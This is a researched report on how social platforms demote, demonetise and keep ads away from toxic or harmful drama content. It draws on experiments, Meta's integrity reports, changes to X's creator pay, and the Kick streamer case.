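In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules, which it called "borderline content", or that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as by claiming that the Earth is flat. It used human evaluators' judgements to train a classifier to identify these videos. The videos stayed online, and YouTube expected the change to affect less than 1% of all videos on the site. That December it reported that the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations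 of channels they did not subscribe to had fallen by 70% on average. YouTube did not publish a list of the videos, so outsiders could not check how many the classifier had misjudged.

Facebook's test targeted harmful drama more closely because it used people's views of a post's wider effects. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that Facebook had asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. Engineers trained a model to predict the "bad for the world" answers and demoted the posts it picked out. People saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. The company then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly, which left more objectionable content in the feed than the first version but did not reduce use. Facebook adopted the second version.

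### Six weeks with toxic posts hidden

The fullest public measurement of what a platform loses by hiding toxic content comes from an experiment that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran in the summer of 2022. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads aimed at American desktop users, to install a browser extension. For two weeks, the extension only recorded what people saw and did. For the next six weeks, it hid every post, comment and reply with a toxicity score above 0.3 from 391 randomly chosen participants, usually in less than half a second. The other 351 saw their usual pages.

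The extension hid 6.6% of what the three platforms served: 7.2% on Twitter, 6.3% on YouTube and 4.9% on Facebook. The average toxicity of what participants saw fell by 73%. On YouTube the extension hid only comments, because it could not assess videos. The table gives the effects from the January 2025 draft. The abstract of the May 2026 revision reports effects in the same directions for time, ads and users' own toxicity.

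| Outcome per user per day | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | −1.3 minutes (−9%) | No clear change | −0.6 minutes (−7%) |
| Ads shown | −2.3 (−27%) | −0.6 (−6%), weak evidence | Not measured |
| Comment sections opened | −24% | −13% | Not measured |
| Toxicity of the user's own posts | −30% | −25% | No clear change |

On Facebook, the number of ads people saw fell three times as much as the time they spent. People scrolled through 23% fewer posts and comments, and Facebook puts its ads between posts. At the average 2022 price of $6.72 per thousand views, the loss was about 1.5 cents per user per day. To make up for it, Facebook would need to charge about 37% more per ad, while Twitter would need to charge only about 6% more.

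No experiment has tested whether advertisers would pay that much for a less toxic platform, as they would have to for moderation to pay for itself. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and his co-authors suspect that advertisers respond weakly. They note that Twitter's average ad price fell from $1.75 per thousand views in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, and recovered to $2.23 in 2024. Prices alone are weak evidence because they leave out the ads that advertisers stopped buying when they left.

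Participants also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 related websites where the extension hid nothing, mainly other social media such as Reddit. Taking the estimates at face value, that is about four fifths of the 2.3 minutes a day they cut from the three platforms. Perhaps they were looking for the arguments the extension had hidden, or perhaps they just had a little more time. Either way, a platform that acts alone loses some of its users' time to rivals.

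Participants' own posts became less toxic even though the extension hid none of them, which suggests that people write with less hostility when they see less of it. If so, a platform that hid toxic posts for everyone would have fewer to hide later. The experiment could not measure this effect, because participants' friends and followers still saw ordinary feeds.

The extension also barely changed the mix of topics people saw. A language model sorted the posts into 26 topics, and the shares of only two changed measurably, both slightly. The share for law, government and politics stayed about the same, so the classifier was not removing political discussion wholesale. Topic shares cannot show whether the classifier hid victims' accounts of abuse.

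Several features of the study limit what a platform could infer about its own revenue. The sample was small, heavy on desktop use and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. When the researchers calculated uncertainty more conservatively, the overall fall in engagement was only marginally significant, although the falls on Facebook and in users' own toxicity held up. The extension also closed the gaps left by hidden posts without changing which posts the platforms chose. A platform could fill those gaps with the next-best posts, which might recover some of the lost time.

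The loss of engagement does not prove that users were worse off. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues examined this in a survey experiment with 4,120 people, some of whom saw more toxic posts than others. Those who saw more were 6.1 percentage points (18%) more likely to open the comments, although doing so took time and earned them nothing. The researchers attribute the effect to curiosity. They then asked participants how much they would need to be paid for a future task that involved reading similar posts.

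The answers differed by type of toxicity. There was only suggestive evidence that people wanted more money to read hateful posts than similar neutral ones, but they did find the hateful posts less entertaining. They wanted no extra money to read profane posts, which they found more entertaining than neutral ones. A platform that hides both types loses engagement with profane posts that people enjoy. A rule against only hateful posts might lose less engagement and better target what people would rather avoid. The curiosity effect is also a reason to test warning labels before relying on them, because labelling a post as hostile might attract clicks.

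In the endline survey, participants whose extension had hidden toxic posts reported no better well-being and did not value the extension more highly. But only about half of the participants answered, so the survey could have missed a moderate benefit.

### Pushing partisan hostility down the feed on X

Demotion leaves posts available, so it might reduce engagement less than hiding them. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024; final version in *Science*, November 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested demotion on a narrower category, political posts that express hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including support for partisan violence, opposition to bipartisan cooperation and a biased reading of politicised facts. A post with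 at least four of them counted as hostile.

The first version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), reports that 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed an extension in July and August 2024 that reordered their "For You" feed on X. After three days without changes, the extension demoted hostile posts for one group for a week, while a control group saw the usual order. A parallel experiment raised hostile posts instead. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw at the start. Demotion moved down an average of 85 a day per person and cut exposure by 91%. The parallel experiment increased exposure by 23%.

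People whose feeds contained less hostility rated the other party 2.1 points warmer on a 100-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. People who saw more hostility rated it 2.5 points colder. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) equates a two-point shift with about three years of change in the American public. Demoting hostile posts also reduced the anger people reported while scrolling by 5.1 points out of 100 and sadness by 3.7 points, but neither effect was still measurable in the survey after the experiment.

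The estimates are too imprecise to show how attitudes vary with exposure. A 91% cut in exposure and a 23% increase shifted attitudes by about the same amount, which might mean that a little extra hostility worsens attitudes a lot, or might be chance. The study also covered a short period in a heated election and only people who used X in a browser, as the computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*.

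The effect on engagement was small, and the two versions of the paper describe it differently. In the first, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, daily visits, likes or reposts. Participants who saw less hostility liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group, a difference that chance could explain. ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* reports that in the published version, people who saw less hostility spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, but engaged with what they saw at slightly higher rates. Since the conclusion changed between versions, the safest reading is that demotion slightly reduced engagement on X over one week.

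In Stray and colleagues' six-month test, two rankers promoted constructive posts, but only the one that also demoted toxic posts measurably reduced polarisation. The difference between the two could have been due to chance, so the evidence for adding demotion is only suggestive.

A platform can also demote posts based on how an account behaves, which requires fewer judgements about content. Northwestern University (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 American users of Bluesky that compared an engagement-ranked feed, a time-ordered feed and one designed to limit the influence of extreme users. The new feed gave less prominence to people who post extremely often and to toxic posts. It cut exposure to toxic content without reducing people's enjoyment of the platform. A rule about posting frequency would spare most victims and reporters, but would also demote a news outlet that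 posts every few minutes and miss a creator who uploads one cruel video a week.

### What happened after Meta removed less

In January 2025 Meta moved in the other direction. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company kept searching for illegal and severe violations but began to rely more on user reports for milder ones. It switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several reviews before removing content. Meta was removing millions of pieces of content each day in December 2024, and had estimated that one or two in every ten might not have broken its rules.

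In the United States, mistakes halved by the end of March 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the later reduction at more than 75%. These figures don't establish that the remaining decisions became more accurate, because a company that halves its removals at random will also halve its mistakes. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals fell by as much as 50% in some areas. Precision, the share of actions that were correct, is a better measure. Meta reports that it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026, compared with the 80–90% implied by the December 2024 estimate.

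Meta also publishes prevalence, an estimate of the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views in late 2024 to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose much more, as the table shows.

| Period | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
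|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | Starting point |
| January–March 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

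The share roughly tripled in 18 months, but the figures don't show how much of the rise the January 2025 change caused. Meta's explanations include its own enforcement, the news and the way it measures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says AI tools would help to measure prevalence in later reports, which makes comparisons over time harder still. Meta also loosened some of its rules in January 2025, including those on discussion of immigration and gender, so posts that no longer break a rule aren't counted, even if they upset many people.

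An average over all views can also hide harm to a few people. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes an outside report on comments aimed at American lawmakers. After Meta reduced moderation, threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, targeted hate from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and bullying from 15,700 to 39,900. Users post hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, so even these increases would barely move Meta's overall figures. The comparison has no control group, and political events may have caused part of the rise. Still, all three categories more than doubled, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the policy did not harm the lawmakers.

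Meta's ad revenue rose 16% from a year earlier in the first quarter of 2025 and, according to EconoTimes, 26% in the third quarter of 2026. Advertisers clearly did not leave in numbers large enough to stop that growth. But nobody knows what revenue would have been without the moderation change, and over the same period Meta improved its ad software while demand for ads moved with the economy. When growth varies between 16% and 26% for other reasons, a gain or loss of one or two percentage points from moderation would be undetectable.

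The toxicity experiment also gives no reason to expect more engagement to have a visible effect on revenue. The experiment hid 4.9% of what people saw on Facebook, while the early 2025 increases in bullying and violent content were between 0.01 and 0.03 percentage points of views, hundreds of times smaller. Most harmful drama is lawful and within the rules, so Meta's prevalence reports don't count it. The Meta episode is therefore evidence that a large platform can narrow its enforcement without a visible commercial penalty, but only weak evidence about what would happen if a platform let harmful drama spread widely, or demoted it.

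### Censorship and secrecy

The main objection to removal and demotion is that they let a private company suppress lawful speech, often by mistake. Defenders of demotion reply that every feed must rank some posts above others and that nobody is entitled to a high position. Chenyan Jia, one of Piccardi's co-authors, told Northeastern Global News (*New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*) that the team, concerned about censorship, removed nothing.

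That distinction matters to someone who searches for a particular post, but much less to its author. In the X experiment, demotion cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% without deleting any, and 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience. Strong demotion can therefore have nearly the same effect as removal. A milder penalty, like the one Facebook adopted for posts that were "bad for the world", is less open to the objection but leaves more harmful content in view.

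The choice of category is just as contestable. Classifying a post as a biased reading of politicised facts requires some standard for an unbiased one. Piccardi and colleagues found that demotion affected Democratic and Republican readers alike, but this does not show that it affected Democratic and Republican authors equally. A platform defending such a rule would have to publish the comparison between authors too. Rules about conduct, such as repeated insults aimed at a named person, are easier to apply evenly and closer to what makes drama harmful.

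The objection about secrecy applies more to demotion than to removal. A creator whose post is removed can usually find out and appeal, and some appeals succeed. A creator whose post is demoted sees only a fall in views, which could also mean the audience lost interest. If 42% of flagged posts are innocent, their creators have no way to get the mistakes corrected, and the platform doesn't receive corrections that could improve its classifier. Meta's figure of one mistake in ten covers removals, so it doesn't show how often Meta demotes posts by mistake.

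Platforms reply that disclosure would help people evade the rules, and they have a point about the exact threshold. A creator who knew that posts were demoted above a score of 0.3 could rewrite a caption until it scored 0.29. But a platform can tell creators when it has demoted their posts, and publish error rates for each category, without releasing the classifier. Secrecy also weakens the policy, because creators who don't know that humiliation clips reach fewer people have less reason to stop making them.

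## Changing what creators are paid for

A platform can also leave a post's ranking unchanged and take away the money it earns. Demonetisation matters only to people who post for income, and most to those who get that income from the platform. Unlike demotion, it is visible to creators. When YouTube restricts the ads on a video, a yellow dollar icon appears beside the video in the creator's account.

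### How platforms withhold pay

A YouTube channel needs at least 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year before its creator can earn from ads. Since 2023, 10 million views of Shorts in 90 days can replace the viewing hours. The channel must also pass a review. Software then checks each video against guidelines that are stricter than the rules for staying online. According to YouTube's *Monetization systems or ‘the ads algorithm’ explained*, the software examines the title, thumbnail, description and tags as well as the video itself. A video that doesn't meet the guidelines gets limited ads or none.

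Other penalties apply to the whole channel. YouTube gives strikes to channels that break its general rules, and can shut down a channel that gets repeated strikes within 90 days. It can also suspend a channel from the partner programme, which stops the ad income from all its videos. The most popular channels can lose their place in the packages that YouTube sells to advertisers at higher prices.

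Whether any of this deters a feud depends on the creator's other income. Suppose the platform normally provides a share s of what a creator earns from a video, and a feud raises the audience by a fraction g. If the platform demonetises the feud completely and the creator's other income grows with the audience, the feud still pays more than an ordinary video when:

(1 − s) × (1 + g) > 1

A creator who gets 80% of their income from the platform would need more than five times the usual audience to come out ahead. At the 24.4% share in EMARKETER's forecast, the creator would need only about 32% more viewers. Both figures assume that sponsors stay. If they leave too, as they do in Khadka's drama model, the feud is much less likely to pay.

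Losing ads may also reduce a video's reach, though in principle it should not. For *Paying Attention to the Algorithm Behind the Curtain*, Dunna, Keith and colleagues checked the pages of YouTube videos at least every two hours between July and September 2020 for the code that loads ads. Only 0.48% of the videos lost their ads after publication, and some of those got them back. But the affected channels' view growth was then 11.8 percentage points lower than expected on average, and 30.3 points lower for channels with 100,000 to 1 million subscribers.

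These estimates do not establish the cause. YouTube may have recommended the channels less, or their creators may have posted less once the work paid less. The sample also deliberately included many controversial channels, which may have lost viewers for other reasons. Still, creators who lose ads may lose viewers as well as ad money.

### What counts towards pay

The formula for dividing money among creators can reward drama even when no video breaks a rule. The table shows how the makers of the invented tutorial and feud clip would split $120. As before, the tutorial has a 1% chance of a comment and a viewing time of 3 minutes, while the feud clip has a 5% chance and a viewing time of 1.5 minutes.

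| The platform divides the pool by | Tutorial and feud, equal views | Tutorial and feud, feud has twice the views |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | $20 and $100 | $11 and $109 |
| Views | $60 and $60 | $40 and $80 |
| Minutes watched | $80 and $40 | $60 and $60 |

Paying creators by views is neutral only if the ranking is neutral. If the feed favours posts that draw comments, a creator who provokes comments gets more views and so earns more.

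X has tried several formulas since it began sharing ad revenue in July 2023.

| Period | What earned money on X |
|---|---|
| July 2023 to November 2024 | Ads shown to paying users among the replies to a post |
| November 2024 to January 2026 | Engagement from users who pay for X Premium, including replies |
| January to September 2026 | Views by Premium users in the home feed |
| Since September 2026 | The same views, but only of posts that X counts as original |

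Under the first formula, a creator needed an argument, or at least a long conversation, to earn much. The Verge's *X twitter ad sharing revenue premium accounts* (2023) reported that an X engineer attributed disappointing payments partly to too few replies and too few paying users in the audience. techyes' *X pay premium users engage with each other* (2024) describes the second formula, which dropped the link to ads in replies. This weakened advertisers' influence over what creators earned, since a Premium user's reply counted whether or not advertisers wanted to appear near it.

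In January 2026 X more than doubled its creator revenue pool and began basing payments on home-feed views (X, *Creator Updates + $1M Article Contest*, 2026). PPC Land's *X doubles creator revenue pool and offers $1M for top article* reports that creators are no longer paid for replies. According to X's *Creator Revenue Sharing*, a view by a subscriber to Premium+, the most expensive tier, may be worth more than a view by a Basic subscriber. Creators therefore earn by attracting the minority who pay for X, whose tastes may differ from those of other users.

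Under the current rules of X's *Original Content Rewards Program*, a view counts only if at least half of the post is visible, and each Premium account counts once per post. To join, a creator needs a Premium subscription, 500 verified followers and 500,000 home-feed views by verified users in the past 90 days, or about 5,600 a day. X excludes posts with a Community Note that readers have rated helpful, posts potentially harmful to viewers, and creators who repeatedly ask for likes or replies. It welcomes commentary and reactions to the news. An insult a creator wrote is original, so it earns as much per view as a careful explanation unless X judges it abusive or harmful.

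It is uncertain how much rage bait these payments produced. Twitter's ranking was already favouring anger when Smitha Milli and colleagues audited it in February 2023, five months before the company began sharing ad revenue. X also changed its ranking and moderation in the following years, so simply comparing posts from before and after the payments began is unreliable. The incentive is clearer. Mild hostility already attracted the most engagement on X, according to *The Politics Attention Makes*, so paying for replies would have rewarded it with money as well as wider reach.

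Other platforms rely more on views and viewing time. YouTube pays creators for ads on their own long videos and for their share of views on Shorts. At its launch in 2024, TikTok's Creator Rewards Program paid only for original videos longer than a minute, and took account of viewing time, audience engagement and how well the video matched popular searches. In October 2024, Facebook combined three older schemes into one that pays for the performance of videos, photos and text posts. None of these formulas covers feuds explicitly, but those that reward longer viewing should favour feuds less than X's early formulas did, if people do watch feuds for less time.

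### Copied and mass-produced posts

Pay rules have recently become stricter about who made a post and how. In July 2025, YouTube changed the name of its rule on repetitious content to refer to "inauthentic" content and made clear that it covers mass-produced videos. Creators may still use AI tools, but a channel that makes near-identical videos from a template cannot earn from ads. In the same month, Meta said it would temporarily stop paying Facebook accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's work and would show all of their posts to fewer people.

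These rules protect other creators as much as viewers. Creators on Shorts and X are paid from a shared pool, so every view of an automated video reduces what other creators earn. An operator whose videos each earn $2 and cost 50 cents to generate can make $1,500 from 1,000 of them, even if hardly anyone likes them. Better software lowers that cost, and cutting off payment is one of the few ways to make the business unprofitable without judging each video's quality.

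X's rules illustrate how hard it is to decide which automated content should earn money. The company excludes content that someone "created or posted using automated means", which could cover anything from a bot farm to a writer who schedules posts in advance. But since March 2026, X has also suspended payments for 90 days to anyone who posts an AI-generated video of an armed conflict without disclosing that AI made it, and a second offence ends payments permanently. Because this penalty applies only to undisclosed videos, it implies that some AI-generated videos can earn money.

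None of these changes directly addresses harmful drama, because a filmed humiliation is usually original, takes effort and has a human author. Stricter originality rules might even help its makers, because fewer creators would share the payment pool.

### The Adpocalypse and the move to Patreon

YouTube's pay rules became much stricter after advertisers left over extremist videos in 2017, a boycott creators call the "Adpocalypse". Creators who had made no such videos also lost income. Some lost up to 80% of their daily income, according to The Daily Dot's *YouTubers warn* (2017). YouTube wrote more detailed guidelines for advertiser-friendly videos, and on 20 February 2018 it added the threshold for subscribers and viewing hours to a programme that had previously had almost no entry requirements.

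The threshold spared YouTube from checking many small channels by cutting off pay to all channels below it, whatever they posted. El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh found that channels that lost eligibility for pay went on to publish fewer and lower-quality videos than channels that kept it. Kumar (2019), in *The algorithmic dance*, argues that the changes gradually altered the kind of content that dominates YouTube. Joseph and Bishop (2024), in *Advertising as governance*, argue that creators learn a platform's priorities, which it otherwise keeps obscure, by watching their income rise and fall.

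Creators who could earn elsewhere did so. Andres, Rossi and Tremblay (2023), in *YouTube “Adpocalypse”*, studied Patreon, where fans pay creators a monthly subscription, usually for exclusive posts. They followed about 11,400 creators in Patreon's video category from August 2017 to August 2018, about 85% of whom had linked to a YouTube channel at some point in that year. They compared how creators with and without a YouTube link changed after YouTube announced stronger enforcement in December 2017.

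Their model explains why a creator would shift effort to Patreon when YouTube pays less. Each unit of effort on YouTube earns the same amount, but each further unit on Patreon earns less than the one before, because creators offer the most profitable perks first. So the creator works on Patreon until the next unit there would earn no more than YouTube pays. Suppose a creator has 10 units of effort, Patreon's pay starts at 8 per unit and falls by 1 with each unit, and YouTube pays 5. The creator puts 3 units into Patreon and 7 into YouTube. If new rules cut YouTube's pay to 2, the creator puts 6 into Patreon and 4 into YouTube. Total income falls from 54.5 to 38, but would have fallen to 33.5 without the shift.

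The data fit this account. After the change, creators with YouTube links posted more subscriber-only content on Patreon and about as many free posts as before. They also gained more paying subscribers. Their exclusive posts got more likes, even after accounting for the extra posts and subscribers, which Andres and colleagues take as a sign of better quality.

The total toxicity of subscriber-only posts rose too. Andres and colleagues could not read the paywalled posts, so they scored the titles with software from Google and its sister company Jigsaw. The average title became no more toxic, so the rise came from the larger number of posts. Some hostile material apparently moved to Patreon, where advertisers have no influence. The study does not measure toxicity on YouTube, so it does not show whether total toxicity across the two sites rose or fell. It also covers only creators whose Patreon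 pages still existed in spring 2022, and it treats every creator with a YouTube link as affected, including those who lost no income.

The most extreme channels find it harder to get payments from fans. *Conspiracy Brokers* (2022) examined YouTube channels that promote conspiracy theories and found that, among those earning money from ads, roughly 35% linked to Patreon and a similar share linked to Amazon. At least 17% of conspiracy channels linked to BitChute and 11% to Rumble, two video sites that present themselves as defenders of free speech. But channels that YouTube had demonetised did not seem to rely on such sources more than other channels did. One explanation is that payment companies have rules too, and Patreon, PayPal and Amazon all banned promoters of the QAnon conspiracy theory. Harmful drama rarely provokes such bans, so its makers probably find it easier to replace lost ad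 income.

### Logan Paul's penalties

In January 2018 YouTube penalised one of its stars, Logan Paul, but let his videos keep earning from ordinary ads. On 31 December 2017 Paul, who had more than 15 million subscribers, had posted a video showing the body of a man who had apparently died by suicide in a Japanese forest. He took it down after an outcry. Ten days after the upload, YouTube removed his channels from Google Preferred, its premium package for advertisers at the time, and put his projects for its subscription service on hold.

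In February, after Paul posted a video of himself firing a Taser at a dead rat, YouTube suspended all ads on his channels for about two weeks. It also announced that in serious cases it could take away a creator's premium status, ad income or eligibility for recommendations. Until then it had mostly judged videos one at a time. The change let it respond to a pattern of conduct. This suits drama better, because a creator can run a campaign of humiliation without any single video breaking the rules.

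The penalties were light compared with the attention Paul received. The ban on ads lasted only weeks and did not cover the merchandise he sold. For a creator of his size, losing premium status probably mattered more as a signal to sponsors than as a loss of income.

### When viewers pay for humiliation

Ad penalties have little effect on creators whose audience pays them directly. Kick, an Australian livestreaming service, attracted streamers by offering them 95% of subscription income, when most streamers on its larger rival Twitch got 50%. Viewers can also send money during a broadcast, so a streamer sees at once which acts bring in money.

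Raphael Graven, known as Jean Pormanove, died on Kick on 18 August 2025, during a broadcast that had run for about 300 hours. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2025), a civil court, found that his channel had shown violence and humiliation for months and had encouraged a young and impressionable audience to pay for more. According to Blocman's (2026) summary of the ruling, *Death of live streamer on kick.com*, the scenes dated back to at least December 2024 and also involved a second man, known as Coudoux, who appeared to be disabled and under guardianship. Kick had known about problem content on the channel since that December, but its procedures had not stopped such content from reappearing.

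Prosecutors said Graven netted about €265,000 from his streams between 2021 and 2025, Reuters reported. He died while he and the others slept. Prosecutors attributed his death probably to causes linked to poor health and a fragile heart, and nobody stood trial for killing him. The two streamers who hurt and insulted him, Safine Hamadi and Owen Cenazandotti, said the scenes were scripted and partly staged. In August 2026 the court in Nice gave Hamadi an 18-month suspended sentence and a €5,000 fine, and Cenazandotti a two-year suspended sentence and a €15,000 fine. It barred both from posting on social networks for six months. It acquitted them of exploiting Graven's psychological frailty, because he had told police before his death that he consented.

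In January 2026 the Parquet de Paris (2026), the Paris prosecutor's office, opened a judicial investigation into Kick and its managers on suspicions including failing to help a person in danger and laundering money as an organised group. Prosecutors also asked for arrest warrants because the managers had not appeared for scheduled interviews. The prosecutors had identified suspicious payments suggesting that Kick and its managers funded the channel directly. No court has ruled on that suspicion, and Kick was still under formal investigation in August.

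If the suspicion proves correct, the platform was paying for the content as well as hosting it. Either way, little of the channel's income came from advertisers, so their leaving would have changed little. The Paris court kept the channel offline but refused to block Kick as a whole, because the channel made up far less than 1% of the platform's content.

A livestreaming company could still use pay to influence what streamers do. It could switch off gifts and subscriptions on a channel as soon as a moderator sees someone being hurt, or ban appeals for money in return for painful or degrading acts. It could also hold a channel's payments until someone has reviewed the recording. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong, the penalty is mild because the streamer still gets the money later. Mistakenly cutting ads from an ordinary video is harder to put right, because the creator can't recover the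 ad income lost during the video's first days.

### Mistakes, small channels and sensitive subjects

Delay can cost creators income because many videos draw most of their audience soon after release. Among the videos that changed status in Dunna and colleagues' data, the median time to a final decision was nearly five days. If a video gets 60% of its views in its first five days and YouTube shows no ads on it during that time, a creator who then wins an appeal earns only about 40% of the ad income the video would otherwise have made.

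Small channels lost ads more often and sooner than popular channels, and got them back less often and more slowly. One reason is that YouTube gives priority in human review to videos with a lot of traffic. This makes sense because a mistake on a popular video loses more money, but a small creator may depend on ad income just as much and has less chance of getting it back. TunePocket's *YouTube Monetization Update* describes a partial remedy, in which YouTube gives a second review to videos that its software has marked for limited ads, without waiting for an appeal. The second review can take longer, so creators give up some speed for accuracy.

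Creators have also tried to work out what triggers the software. In 2019 three YouTubers uploaded two-second videos with no content, using roughly 15,000 different words as titles (Tubefilter, 2019). They concluded that YouTube was unfairly demonetising videos with LGBTQ terms in the title. The test isolates the effect of a word well, but real videos give the software much more to go on, so the error rate for ordinary videos could have been lower. Creators who make videos about their own lives still had reason to worry, and those who suspect that a word costs them money can avoid the word or the whole subject.

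Popular journalism has the same problem. PPC Land's *YouTube's demonetization system silences journalism while fraud thrives* describes a 37-minute video by the financial analyst Patrick Boyle about inconsistencies in the FBI's files on Jeffrey Epstein. It reached a million views in two days, 40% ahead of his previous best, before YouTube removed its ads. Views then stopped climbing, but a single case cannot show that the penalty was the cause, since interest in news also fades quickly. After a human review, YouTube cited its rule on "controversial issues".

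YouTube loosened that rule in January 2026. The rule had limited ads on videos that focused on such subjects, even if they were fictional or contained nothing graphic. According to The Republic, videos that dramatise or discuss domestic abuse, self-harm, suicide, adult sexual abuse, abortion or sexual harassment can now earn full ad income if they avoid graphic descriptions and images. Videos that focus on child abuse, child sex trafficking or eating disorders still cannot. According to Tubefilter's *YouTube removes the guesswork by expanding monetization for controversial content* (2026), YouTube's policy team presented the change as an update to what "advertisers define as controversial issues".

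Other recent changes have loosened some ad rules and tightened others. YouTube now allows ads on videos that feature gun magazines holding 30 rounds; the limit used to be 29. In March 2026 it barred ads from shocking videos that show gore and young-looking characters, human or not, in distress.

Since the January change, YouTube has decided whether to pay for a video based on how it treats its subject, rather than on the subject itself. A survivor can now describe abuse and be paid for the video, which the old rule made difficult. A drama channel can also be paid for spending weeks on one creator's accusations of abuse against another, as long as it leaves out the graphic detail. To tell the two apart, reviewers would have to use YouTube's restrictions on demeaning content and ask whom a video targets and what it does to them.

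## Keeping ads away from risky content

A platform can also leave a post online at the same rank and move the ad. Placement controls let each advertiser choose what its ads may appear beside. They cost a platform less than demotion does, because users see the same posts and another advertiser can usually buy the slot.

### From a shared list to a single ad

Most of these tools grew out of a framework that the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) published in September 2020. It listed 11 sensitive categories, including terrorism, hate speech and online piracy. GARM, an industry group that closed in 2024 after X sued it, later added misinformation. Each category has a floor, meaning content that should never carry ads, and three tiers of risk above it. Rijo explains that the tier depends on how a post treats its subject. The table shows how the three settings of Meta's inventory filter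 correspond to the tiers.

| Level | How the content treats the subject | Expanded setting | Moderate setting | Limited setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | In a way no advertiser should fund | No ads | No ads | No ads |
| High risk | Glamorised or gratuitous | Ads | No ads | No ads |
| Medium risk | Drama in entertainment, breaking news, opinion | Ads | Ads | No ads |
| Low risk | Education, science, news features | Ads | Ads | Ads |

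Breaking news about a war is in the same tier as a war film, so an advertiser that picks the strictest setting avoids both. Harmful drama fits the framework less well because a feud with no slurs, nudity or violence may match none of its categories. In that case, even the Limited setting would leave ads beside it.

On the open web, verification firms such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS) scan pages in advance and store a rating for each, because an ad auction closes within milliseconds. The advertiser chooses which ratings to avoid and can add blocklists of keywords and sites. When an ad slot on a page comes up for sale, the advertiser's buying software looks up the rating and bids only if the page is acceptable. If the advertiser wins, the verification firm's code loads with the ad and checks the page again. It then reports what it found or blocks the ad before it displays.

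Pages that nobody has scanned have no safety rating, so advertisers have to decide whether to refuse them all. According to Rijo, the standard message offering an ad slot for sale also has no field for a safety rating, so each verification firm sends its ratings through its own system. An advertiser that changes firms may therefore get a different definition of safe.

Social media companies do most of the work of keeping ads away from risky content themselves. Google, Meta, TikTok and Amazon's Twitch each offer a filter with three levels. On X, an advertiser can also list up to 4,000 keywords and 2,000 accounts to avoid, according to PPC Land's *Grok is now a brand safety tool*. X's announcement, *3rd-Party Brand Safety Measurement Is Now Live*, says the keyword control covers the posts directly above and below an ad in the home timeline. An ad would therefore still count as well placed if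 a humiliation clip appeared two posts above it.

On its *Sensitivity Settings* page, X warns that its strictest sensitivity setting reduces reach and may raise prices. X recommends the standard setting for most advertisers on that page, but recommends the strictest one for every campaign in the pitch document it circulated in 2026.

Advertisers can also hide comments under their own ads, although only about 5% of brands pay for dedicated tools for this, according to Park and De Freitas. They found that the benefit depends on which comments a brand hides and whether people can see that the brand has hidden them. X lists hidden replies on a clearly labelled page, while Facebook doesn't show users which comments a brand has hidden.

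### What X, YouTube and TikTok claim

X now also uses Grok to score posts before ads run next to them. In its pitch document, the Brand Suitability Playbook, X reports average scores above 99.99% for brand safety and above 97% for brand suitability. On a campaign of 10 million ad views, that would mean fewer than 1,000 beside content below the safety floor and fewer than 300,000 beside content that was merely unsuitable. X attributes the figures to its own data and to measurements by IAS and DoubleVerify. In the same document, X also cites the two firms' finding that 99% of measured ads met the floor, which would allow 100 times as many failures.

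Outsiders can check only part of how X keeps ads away from risky content. PPC Land's *IAS quietly extended X to profiles* (2026) reports that IAS measures ads after they have run on the main timeline in six countries and, since January 2026, on profile pages. IAS doesn't measure search results, replies or most of the screen where people view photos and videos. It can screen content before an ad runs only for full-screen vertical video in the United States. IAS has not endorsed X's overall scores, and even if its software agreed with Grok, both could be wrong.

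To check its software, YouTube has trained raters review 1,000 videos sampled from ad views on ordinary videos and another 1,000 from Shorts every weekday. It reports the share that fall below the floor as a 60-day average. PPC Land's *YouTube Shorts gets its first MRC brand safety accreditation* (2026) reports that this error rate stayed under 1% throughout the previous year. YouTube puts the margin of error at between 5% and 10% of the measured value. A simple random sample of at most 120,000 videos over 60 days can be that precise only if the true rate is above about 0.3%.

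At an error rate of 0.3% to 1%, 30,000 to 100,000 of 10 million ads would appear beside content below the floor, at least 30 times as many as X's headline figure implies. The gap more likely comes from the two companies measuring different things than from X being that much safer, so advertisers should not compare their percentages directly.

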